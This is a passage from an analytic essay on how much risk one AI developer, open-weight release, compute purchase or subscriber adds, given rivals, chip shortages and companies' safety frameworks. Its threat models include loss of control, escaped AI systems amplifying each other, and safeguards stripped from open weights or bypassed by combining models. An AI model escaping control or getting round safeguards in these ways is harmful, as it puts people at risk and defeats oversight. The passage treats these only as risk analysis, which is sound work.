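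People can also build on a released model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes how a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without special knowledge. It recommends judging a release by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it. OpenAI tried to do this with its fine-tuning, but only with the methods of the time, and people will keep improving the weights for years.

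Improvements count as effects of the release only if they work better on the new model than on the others. A new fine-tuning method that works equally well on every open model doesn't count, because it raises M along with c.

Sometimes a release makes other systems less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open model might therefore add to the risk even if it isn't the best available, by helping attackers exploit a better closed model.

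A release can also help other developers publish stronger models sooner. Suppose the next open model would raise expected deaths from 100,000 to 200,000 a year, and the release lets that model's developer finish a month early. That month adds about 8,000 expected deaths to whatever the original release added during its own lead. As in the last section, the actor changes when a threshold is crossed. Greenblatt is particularly wary of releases that reveal important training advances to other developers.

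Some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, grow with the amount of use rather than the capability of the best model, because each additional user can hurt additional people. Even for these harms, a model's share of use overstates the effect of its release if users would otherwise have used something else. If scammers use a new model for 20% of all scams, and would have carried out 90% of those with another model, the release is responsible for 2% of all scams.

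A lower price can greatly increase use even when capability doesn't rise. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model is less capable, but an attacker could make 38 attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 54%. But extra attempts don't help if the model can't complete a necessary step at all, and on a live network many failed attempts could alert the defenders.

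A model's share of use matters more directly for accidents. When many applications rely on the same base model, a flaw in it can make them fail together, and the model's share of applications determines how many fail. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Even so, the effect of the release is the difference between this outcome and what would happen if the same applications relied on other models with flaws of their own.

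Open weights also have benefits, and Greenblatt thinks these probably outweigh the deaths in his example. Researchers outside the large companies can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, which may help them find ways to keep more powerful systems under control. Open models also show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt still wouldn't campaign for such releases, because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefits are uncertain. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and keep running without human help.

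Greenblatt puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A release that adds 33,000 deaths through bioweapons would therefore break even if it reduced that number by one part in 50,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also raise the risk of takeover, for instance by helping outsiders make AI more capable. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his judgement about whether open weights would lower these risks more than they raise them.

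An estimate of a release's benefits should use the same counterfactual as the estimate of its harms. A researcher who can already download an equivalent model gains little from another one, so a release that adds almost no risk because it duplicates an existing model probably adds little to safety research either. One critic of Greenblatt's argument said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mainly with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which reach a dangerous level later than large ones.

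## Should a purchase of compute count by its share of all compute?

Judging an actor by its share of the total seems most reasonable for compute because compute adds up across actors, unlike the capabilities of published models. But the earlier examples assumed that the other companies would hold 90 units whether or not one more company bought 10.

When chips are scarce, a company gets some of its chips by outbidding other buyers, so its purchase adds fewer chips to the world's total than the company receives. But the same purchase can greatly increase a smaller total that may matter more, such as the compute of the leading AI developer.

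### How much of a purchase is new supply

Economists have estimated this effect for food. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) describes what happens if a million new customers each start buying a chicken a week. The price rises, some existing customers buy less, and total consumption goes up by less than a million chickens a week. The paper cites an estimate by the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk that farms produce about 760,000 more chickens for every million that new customers buy.

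The result depends on how producers and other buyers respond to the price. Let e be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%. Let d be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the market sells Q chips, a new buyer takes x, and the price rises by a small fraction r. Producers then make e × r × Q more chips, and other buyers take d × r × Q fewer. Those two amounts have to add up to x, so the part that comes from new production is:

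Net addition to the total = x × e / (e + d)

If e is 0.2 and d is 0.8, buying 100 chips raises total output by 20 chips, and other buyers buy 80 fewer. If those 100 chips are 1% of the market, the price rises by 1%, output rises by 0.2%, and everyone else's purchases fall by 0.8%.

Only the ratio of e to d matters. The estimate for chicken implies that supply responds to price about three times as strongly as other buyers do. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik 2009) reproduces estimates for other foods from a draft of Norwood and Lusk's book. By these estimates, total consumption falls by 0.56 pounds when someone gives up a pound of milk, and by 0.91 of an egg when someone gives up an egg.

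For the company that ends up with 10 of 100 units, a net addition of a fifth means that the others would have held 98 units without its purchase, rather than 90. Under the belief that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000, the purchase adds 0.002 to the probability of harm, so the company's share of the risk (0.010) is now five times too high. Under the belief that the threshold is close to 105, the purchase adds 0.078, still about five times the company's share of the risk (0.016). Under this second belief, displacement removes four fifths of the units but only half of the effect, because the last two units are the most likely to cross the threshold.

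### The shortage of 2026

The evidence on e and d for AI chips is indirect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. Memory has also become much scarcer. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast form of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory. Three companies make about 90% of all DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

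The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, reports that the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Even if output had grown by a fifth in response, which is a guess, e would be only about 0.1. But the price of ordinary memory is an imperfect guide to the price of AI memory, because manufacturers have been moving production from one to the other.

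For 2027, e may be close to zero. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that by early August manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get next year's output. According to *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (CNews, 2026), Samsung has already sold all the HBM4, its latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027. Unlike Richard's T-shirt business, Samsung has no buffer of unsold stock. A company that wants more of that memory has to get it from another customer, so its purchase moves compute between companies without increasing the total.

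A purchase can still add substantially to the total during a shortage, because other buyers may respond to the price as weakly as producers do. AI companies that would pay almost any price for chips have a low d, so extra production can supply much of the purchase even if producers respond weakly. The table shows how many chips a purchase of 100 adds to the total.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Other buyers respond strongly (d = 0.8) | Other buyers respond weakly (d = 0.2) |
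|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 79 | 94 |

The answer also depends on who the other buyers are, and some of them make phones and laptops. CNews reports that Samsung's analysts expect worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. When a manufacturer switches production lines from phone memory to AI memory, the compute available for AI rises even if total memory production stays the same. Supply to AI companies is therefore more elastic than the supply of memory as a whole. This can't continue for long, because AI data centres are projected to use about 70% of the world's DRAM this year, according to Engadget. Once they use nearly all of it, an AI company that buys more memory will mostly be taking it from other AI companies.

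### Orders today and factories later

Over a longer period, high prices and full order books lead manufacturers to build more. Hedden made a similar point about ranchers, who may produce less in the years after their profits fall. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, estimate that this adjustment takes six months to a year in farming, and expect it to come from farmers who were barely making a living. The blog post *How much does consumption affect production?* suggests that, given enough time, production falls by one chicken for every chicken that someone gives up, though it presents this as a starting assumption rather than a measurement.

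Memory production takes much longer than chicken production to respond to demand. *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz) reports that the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. One of its new plants, costing $13 billion, should also open that year. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects supply to match demand no earlier than late 2028.

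Today's customers are helping to get those plants built. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung's agreements with ten large customers cover 60–70% of its capacity. These promises to buy make a new plant less risky, though they may not involve payment in advance. High prices also give manufacturers more money to invest. Samsung plans to raise its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, according to *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg.

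A company that plans to buy 100 chips every year might therefore add only 20 to the total in 2027 but nearly 80 a year in the 2030s, if e rises from 0.2 to 3 and d stays at 0.8. The right figure to use depends on when the company thinks the total could reach a dangerous level. If that could happen in 2027, new plants will come too late to matter. A one-off purchase also gives a manufacturer much less reason to build a plant than a commitment lasting many years.

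Even in the long run, supply may respond less to purchases of compute than to purchases of chicken. McMullen and Halteman assume competition among many small producers, whereas each of the three memory manufacturers can see that a new plant will lower the price of everything it sells. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity once the shortage ends, and fear of that could make manufacturers build less. If they build too much anyway, prices will fall and the orders placed during the shortage will have led to more compute than anyone planned.

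A new plant is also a threshold, since manufacturers can't build a thousandth of one. Isaacs and colleagues argue that a small buyer should still use the average effect per purchase. If a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise 760,000 more chickens, the expected effects of the purchases, taken one after another, must add up to 760,000. They average 0.76, so they can't all be less than that. A buyer who uses a much lower figure therefore needs a reason to think that their own purchase matters much less than the others. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a shop worker, who could have such a reason if they know the shop's ordering policy and its monthly sales.

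A university that rents a few chips from a cloud company doesn't know whether its purchase will decide if a plant goes ahead, so the average is its best estimate. A company that negotiates directly with Samsung may be able to find this out about its order. If it can, its expected effect could be close to zero or as large as the plant's whole output, depending on the answer, and it would be careless to use the average without asking.

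### The world's compute, one developer's compute or one training run

The world's total compute matters if the danger depends on how many AI systems can run at once, no matter who runs them. But some dangers may depend on whether a single developer has enough compute to automate its own research, or on the size of the largest training run, because a model becomes dangerous only after a certain amount of training. The same purchase can affect these three quantities very differently.

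Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how to add up different kinds of chips by converting them into Nvidia H100-equivalents, based on how many operations each can perform per second. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. By this measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 12–16 million were in operation.

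The table gives estimates of the compute that five developers used at that time, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the share of the operating total that each estimate implies.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of 12–16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10–13% |
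| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4–5% |

Shares of ownership are quite different from these shares of use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use.

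A deal from 2026 shows how much a purchase's share depends on the total it is measured against. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The chips were already there, so the deal added nothing to the world's compute at first. But Colossus 1 alone was equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025, and about half of what xAI had used. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If that money helps xAI expand Colossus 2, the deal will raise the world's total later.

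Suppose the world has 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, OpenAI buys 500,000 and a university buys 1,000, and a fifth of each purchase is new supply.

| | OpenAI buys 500,000 | A university buys 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase as a share of the world's compute | 3% | 0.006% |
| Change in the world's compute | up 100,000 (0.6%) | up 200 (0.001%) |
| Change in the compute of the largest developer | up 500,000 (29%) | down about 90 |
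| Change in the largest training run | anything from none to a large increase | none |

The 3% share for OpenAI's purchase is about five times too high as a measure of what the purchase adds to the world's compute, and about nine times too low as a measure of how much it enlarges the biggest developer. The university's purchase slightly reduces OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI would have bought some of the 800 chips the university takes from other buyers. The table's figures are based on the assumption that OpenAI would have bought 11% of them, in line with its share of the world's compute. If the danger depends on the leading developer's compute, the university's purchase makes the world very slightly safer, even though it raises the university's share of all compute.

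An actor's rank matters as well as its size. If Anthropic had bought the 500,000 instead, it would have had about 1.69 million, and the largest developer's compute would have stayed roughly the same. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the confidence intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

A purchase's effect on the largest training run depends more on how the developer uses its chips than on how many it buys. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and training. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Such a developer could make its largest run much bigger by combining chips it already has.

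The different totals may move closer together. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point, either developer could grow quickly only if the whole industry did or if it took chips from the other, so its purchases would have to come largely from new supply or from its main rival.

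### Thresholds that fall and thresholds that lawmakers choose

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a danger appears at a certain level of capability, the threshold measured in chips falls over time, and the total can cross it even if nobody buys more chips. This weakens the evidence from a safe record. If 90 units were safe last year and algorithms are now twice as efficient, 90 units today are equivalent to 180 then, so last year's record rules out thresholds only up to 45 of today's units.

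Faster algorithmic progress also means that each purchase moves the date of a crossing less. In the earlier example, a company that always added 10% to a total that tripled every year brought the crossing forward by 32 days. If algorithms also double in efficiency every year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the same 10% brings the crossing forward by ln 1.1 / ln 6 years, or about 19 days.

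Several laws contain compute thresholds, but these shouldn't be used as estimates of T. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, although it can argue that its model is an exception. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and because it separates the largest models from the rest. The tenfold difference between the laws doesn't show that legislators disagree about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

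Leading developers can pass these levels easily. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025 would have needed less than two days. Crossing a legal threshold changes what a developer has to do, and if the duties work, a model just above the threshold may be safer than one just below it. Treating 10<sup>26</sup> as the point where harm begins would therefore be a mistake, and would wrongly imply that further purchases make no difference because developers crossed that point long ago.

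### The price of offsetting a chatbot subscription

Most people affect the amount of compute only by paying for AI services. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (MichaelDickens, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the donation to AI safety charities that would cancel out the harm of a subscriber's payment. The average estimate is $0.87 per dollar of subscription, or about $17 a month for a $20 monthly subscription. The median is only $0.06 per dollar.

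The model first assumes a dollar of revenue makes an AI company more valuable. Typical startups are worth about seven times their revenue, but investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue. The company can then raise more money, and the model assumes it raises and spends 5% to 20% of its value. At seven times revenue, a dollar spent on a subscription leads to $0.35 to $1.40 of extra spending.

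MichaelDickens then divides the extra spending by the $66 billion that he expects all frontier AI companies to spend in 2026, and multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting all the harm they do. He estimates that cost at between $300 million and $10 billion, assuming that AI safety groups spend $30–100 million a year and would need 10 to 100 times as much. For example, if a subscription leads to $1 of extra spending and offsetting all the harm would cost $5 billion, the subscriber owes 5/66 of a dollar, or about eight cents.

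The average is far above the median because a few combinations of inputs give very large results. Multiplying the highest figures the post mentions for each input gives $1.09. Since half the results are no higher than $0.06, an average of $0.87 requires some of the others to be well above $1.09. A subscriber who wants to offset the expected harm should use the average, but it depends heavily on values more extreme than any the post discusses.

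The model applies the share-of-the-total view to money by dividing the harm by total spending. A dollar is one part in 66 billion of that spending, so the model assigns it one part in 66 billion of the harm. As with compute, this is correct only if a 1% increase in spending raises the expected harm by 1%. If it raises the harm by only 0.2%, the average donation should be about $0.17.

The model also treats the subscriber's donation as doing as much good as the average dollar spent on safety, and MichaelDickens acknowledges that the real figure could be higher or lower. Errors in the two assumptions can cancel out. Let a be the harm of the next dollar of AI spending divided by the harm of the average dollar, and let b be the same ratio for the good that safety donations do. The correct donation is then the model's figure multiplied by a/b. If a and b are both 0.2, the model gives the right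 answer even though both assumptions are wrong. If the next safety dollar does more good than the average one, because the best projects still lack money, the subscriber owes less.

The figure of $66 billion is also miscalculated. MichaelDickens estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised $63 billion in 2025, and assumes that the money will last 18 months and that these companies account for half of the industry's spending. Those numbers give $84 billion a year. Leaving out Anthropic's $13 billion gives almost exactly the published figure, which may explain the mistake. Correcting it lowers the average donation to about $0.68.

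Later figures are much higher. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and was due to spend $6 billion in the second. If its spending stayed at $6 billion a quarter, its total for the year would be $21 billion. The two companies would then spend $71 billion, excluding staff costs, which is more than the model assumed for the whole industry. If they account for half of the industry's spending, the total is at least $142 billion, and the average donation falls to about $0.40 and the median to about $0.03.

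Epoch AI expects nearly $1 trillion a year of spending on all AI data centres and chips, but this much larger figure isn't comparable. It includes compute for advertising, recommendations and other purposes, and adding it to what developers pay in rent would count the same chips twice. If AI companies' growth also makes their harm more expensive to offset, the subscriber's donation may not fall at all, because doubling both the industry's spending and the cost of offsetting its harm leaves the model's result unchanged.

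Some people reply that one subscription has no real effect on what an AI company spends, because these companies aren't short of money. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it could raise it by selling shares. On this view, a subscription might raise the share price slightly, so that existing shareholders give up a little less of the company, but it wouldn't change the company's plans.

That could be true, but it doesn't depend on the subscription being small. If the company can always raise what it needs, a million subscriptions at $20 a month, or $240 million a year, wouldn't change its plans either. If a million subscriptions would change its plans, the argument by Isaacs and colleagues applies, and a subscriber needs some reason to think that their own payment matters less than the rest. Revenue does seem to affect how much compute the companies can buy. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's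 annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and says that growth in revenue and funding allows Anthropic and OpenAI to secure more of the world's compute. Whether investors will buy another billion dollars of shares probably also depends on how many people pay for the product.

The shortage provides a better argument for the subscriber. In a year when manufacturers have already sold all their memory, more money for AI companies mostly raises prices and moves chips from one company to another. The subscription adds little to the world's compute, though it may still help one developer grow by buying chips that its rivals would have bought. The model is also based on revenue rather than profit, so it leaves out the compute that the subscriber uses. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses $30 worth of compute leaves the company with less to spend on its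 next AI model.

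## How much does one more risky developer add when rivals already take the risk?

Some AI disasters don't depend on developers' combined actions reaching a threshold, because each developer could lose control of its own system whatever its rivals do. In the blog post that compared AI developers to careless pandemic laboratories, David Krueger of the University of Montreal counts three to ten leading AI companies and suggests, as a first approximation, that each adds between a third and a tenth of the total risk. He doubts that dividing an unacceptable risk of human extinction by three, or even ten, would make it acceptable.

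A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it by then, meaning that its goals are safe enough that it won't. The first such AI determines the outcome, because an aligned one would stop later ones from doing harm. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%, and the first one built has a 90% chance of being misaligned, so the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share of the total risk. The first added 72 points and the second 14.4.

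The third developer's effect would still be small even if an aligned system gave no protection against the others. Each developer would then have an independent 72% chance of killing everyone, and the third would raise the total risk from 92.2% to 97.8%. That increase of 5.6 percentage points is about a sixth of what the third developer would be assigned if the total were split equally among the three.

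But who gets there first matters a great deal when some developers are more careful than others. Another reader objected that people who defend Anthropic's existence think it improves the odds of a good future, not that it adds little risk. In the first reply's model, it can improve those odds. If the third developer has a 50% chance of aligning its system and the other two still have 10%, its arrival lowers the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 76.1%, because it sometimes beats the less careful developers. If its chance were about 19%, its arrival would leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

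The result reverses if the developers are less likely to succeed. If each has only a 20% chance of reaching the lethal capability, two careless developers create a 32.4% risk. Adding the careful third one raises it to 37.4%, because if the third succeeds, it will often be the only one that does. To justify entering, a developer therefore has to be both safer than its rivals and fairly sure that they would reach the capability without it.

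Krueger accepted that his first estimate was too simple. He wrote that harms from several developers are partly overdetermined, and that the estimate works better when the risk is small. He kept his moral objection and still thought developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks.

He also observed that very large risks change the kind of problem the developers face. A developer whose project has a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, has good reason not to start. If all the developers see this, each would be happy to hold back as long as the others did, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by going ahead even if the others held back. In the three-developer example, one developer holding back alone lowers the risk by 2.88 percentage points, while all three holding back lowers it by 89.28.

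### Separate risks and shared ones

The first section showed that a developer with a chance p of causing a disaster adds p × (1 − q) when the others have an independent chance q between them. If there are n developers and each has the same chance p, the others all avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, so:

Marginal effect of one developer = p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>

Equal share of the total risk = [1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>] / n

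The table gives both for five developers.

| Risk from each developer | Total risk | One developer's marginal effect | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 points | 0.98 points |
| 10% | 41.0% | 6.6 points | 8.2 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 8.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 19.4 points |

As in the earlier example with ten developers, the equal share is a good approximation only when the risks are small. The marginal effect also falls between the last two rows, even though every developer has become more dangerous. It peaks when p equals 1/n, which is 20% here. Beyond that point, a company could truthfully report that its marginal risk was falling while its own system became more dangerous, because its rivals' systems were becoming more dangerous too.

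The benefit of being careful shrinks in the same way. If the other four developers each carry a 50% risk, a company that cuts its own from 50% to 25% lowers the total risk by only 1.6 percentage points. If the other four carry 1% each, the same improvement lowers it by 24 points.

These figures assume that each developer's chance of failure is independent of the others'. Krueger thinks this is wrong because the companies all use similar technology. If nobody knows whether that technology is safe, the companies will tend to fail or succeed together.

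Suppose again that each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If their risks are fully correlated, either all five would cause one or none would. The total risk is then 10% however many developers there are, so removing one of the five doesn't reduce it. Now suppose the risks are partly correlated because the developers share a method that has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed. Each developer has an 82% chance of causing a disaster if the method is flawed and a 2% chance if it isn't, so each one's overall risk is still 10%.

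| How the five risks are related | Total risk | One developer's marginal effect | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41.0% | 6.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Partly shared | 18.6% | 1.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Fully shared | 10.0% | none | 2.0 points |

In the partly shared case, nearly all of the 1.7 points come from cases where the method is sound and this developer makes a mistake of its own. If the method is flawed, the other four developers will almost certainly cause the disaster anyway.

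A company that relies on full correlation can't also make the common claim that its own approach is safer than its rivals', because a different approach would make its risk at least partly separate. Although no single developer can reduce a fully shared risk by leaving, the five together could remove all 10 points by not using the method.

More developers may also make the others less careful by intensifying the competition, as Krueger notes. If four developers each pose a 1% risk, and the arrival of a fifth that also poses a 1% risk raises each of theirs to 1.25%, the total risk rises by 1.92 percentage points, about twice as much as if the others hadn't reacted. Williams and colleagues also mention that several escaped AI systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, in which case the risk from two systems could be more than the sum of the separate risks.

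### Rules that let a company follow its rivals

Companies have written some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, the public policies that set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of capability. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

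OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The section allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI would also have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

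Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (in force from May 2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The first version, from 2023, had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the authorities. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024.

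Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. This tests whether the model is pivotal, so a second model that made the same attack possible would not be critical, however dangerous it was.

OpenAI's conditions differ greatly in strictness. Suppose that five companies each carry an independent 1% risk, for a total risk of 4.9%. One of them drops its safeguards, which raises its own risk to 10% and the total to 13.5%. If the other four relax their safeguards until they carry 9% each, all four are still more protective than the first company, but the total rises to 38.3%. The four followers add nearly three times as much risk as the first company did. The promise to stay more protective than the worst developer wouldn't have prevented their increase, but the condition about overall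 risk would have if the companies had applied it honestly, because the first follower alone adds 7 percentage points.

The same condition lets a company relax its safeguards much further when attackers can choose which model to use. If every attacker uses the least protected model, and that model creates a 10% risk, the total stays at 10% whether the other four companies keep strong safeguards or relax them until each of their models would create a 9% risk. A company's rule about its rivals could therefore be reasonable for some kinds of misuse but reckless for accidents or loss of control.

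The case for such rules is that safeguards take time and money, and add little safety if a dangerous rival model is already available. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's latest monitoring at about 20%. Companies may also fear losing business to less careful competitors, though Williams and colleagues found no framework that gave this as a reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, warns that companies may be unable to sustain a fixed standard if others ignore it and no industry-wide rules exist.

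OpenAI's clause may not last in its 2025 form. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, and Constantin reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A company also doesn't have to use a permissive clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

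### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy has no such general commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require government help.

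In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

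This is a bolder claim than the one in the 2025 exception, where Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk. Anthropic now argues that its withdrawal could make the world more dangerous, which means its marginal effect on risk would be negative. In the earlier example, the careful third developer reduced the risk when its rivals each had an 80% chance of success, but not when they each had a 20% chance. Anthropic's argument depends on the same two conditions, and the existence of less careful rivals doesn't establish either of them. Its rivals would have to reach dangerous capabilities about as soon without it, and its own models or research would have to be safer by enough to outweigh the risk it adds.

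The policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that can roughly automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

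The formula p × (1 − q) supports strictness when rivals are far behind or very safe, because q is then low. It gives less support to dropping the commitment when one rival is close and careless. Suppose the rivals have a 20% chance between them of causing a catastrophe (q) and Anthropic has an independent 5% chance (p). Anthropic then adds 4 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 5 if its rivals were perfectly safe. Its reason to be careful is still four fifths as strong as it would be with perfectly safe rivals, yet the commitment to delay no longer applies. However, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in its current policy it promises to consider this seriously in cases the commitments don't cover.

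Anthropic has also made it harder to use arguments about rivals without disclosing them. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic defines the argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because Anthropic can't treat a risk as fixed if rivals would reduce it once Anthropic did.

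### When weaker safeguards leave the risk unchanged

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how well protected it is, and how relaxing the safeguards would change the overall risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that struggles to assess its own model is unlikely to be able to "rigorously confirm" anything about a rival's. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model may look less protected than it is.

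Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

A company that removes its model's safeguards can add risk even when a rival already offers an equally capable unprotected model, because some attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't run it. Suppose 100 people a year want to carry out an attack, and each would have a 0.1% chance of success with help from an unprotected model. Only 60 of them know about the rival's model and can run it. The other 40 use the company's better-known model, whose safeguards stop them. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.06 a year. If the company decides its safeguards are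 pointless and removes them, the number rises to 0.1, an increase of two thirds.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two steps that must both succeed. The rival's model gives an attacker a 90% chance on the first step and 10% on the second, while the company's model gives 10% and 90%. The attacker has a 9% chance of completing the attack with either model alone, but an 81% chance when using each model for its stronger step. If the company compares only the two 9% figures, it might wrongly conclude that its model adds no risk.

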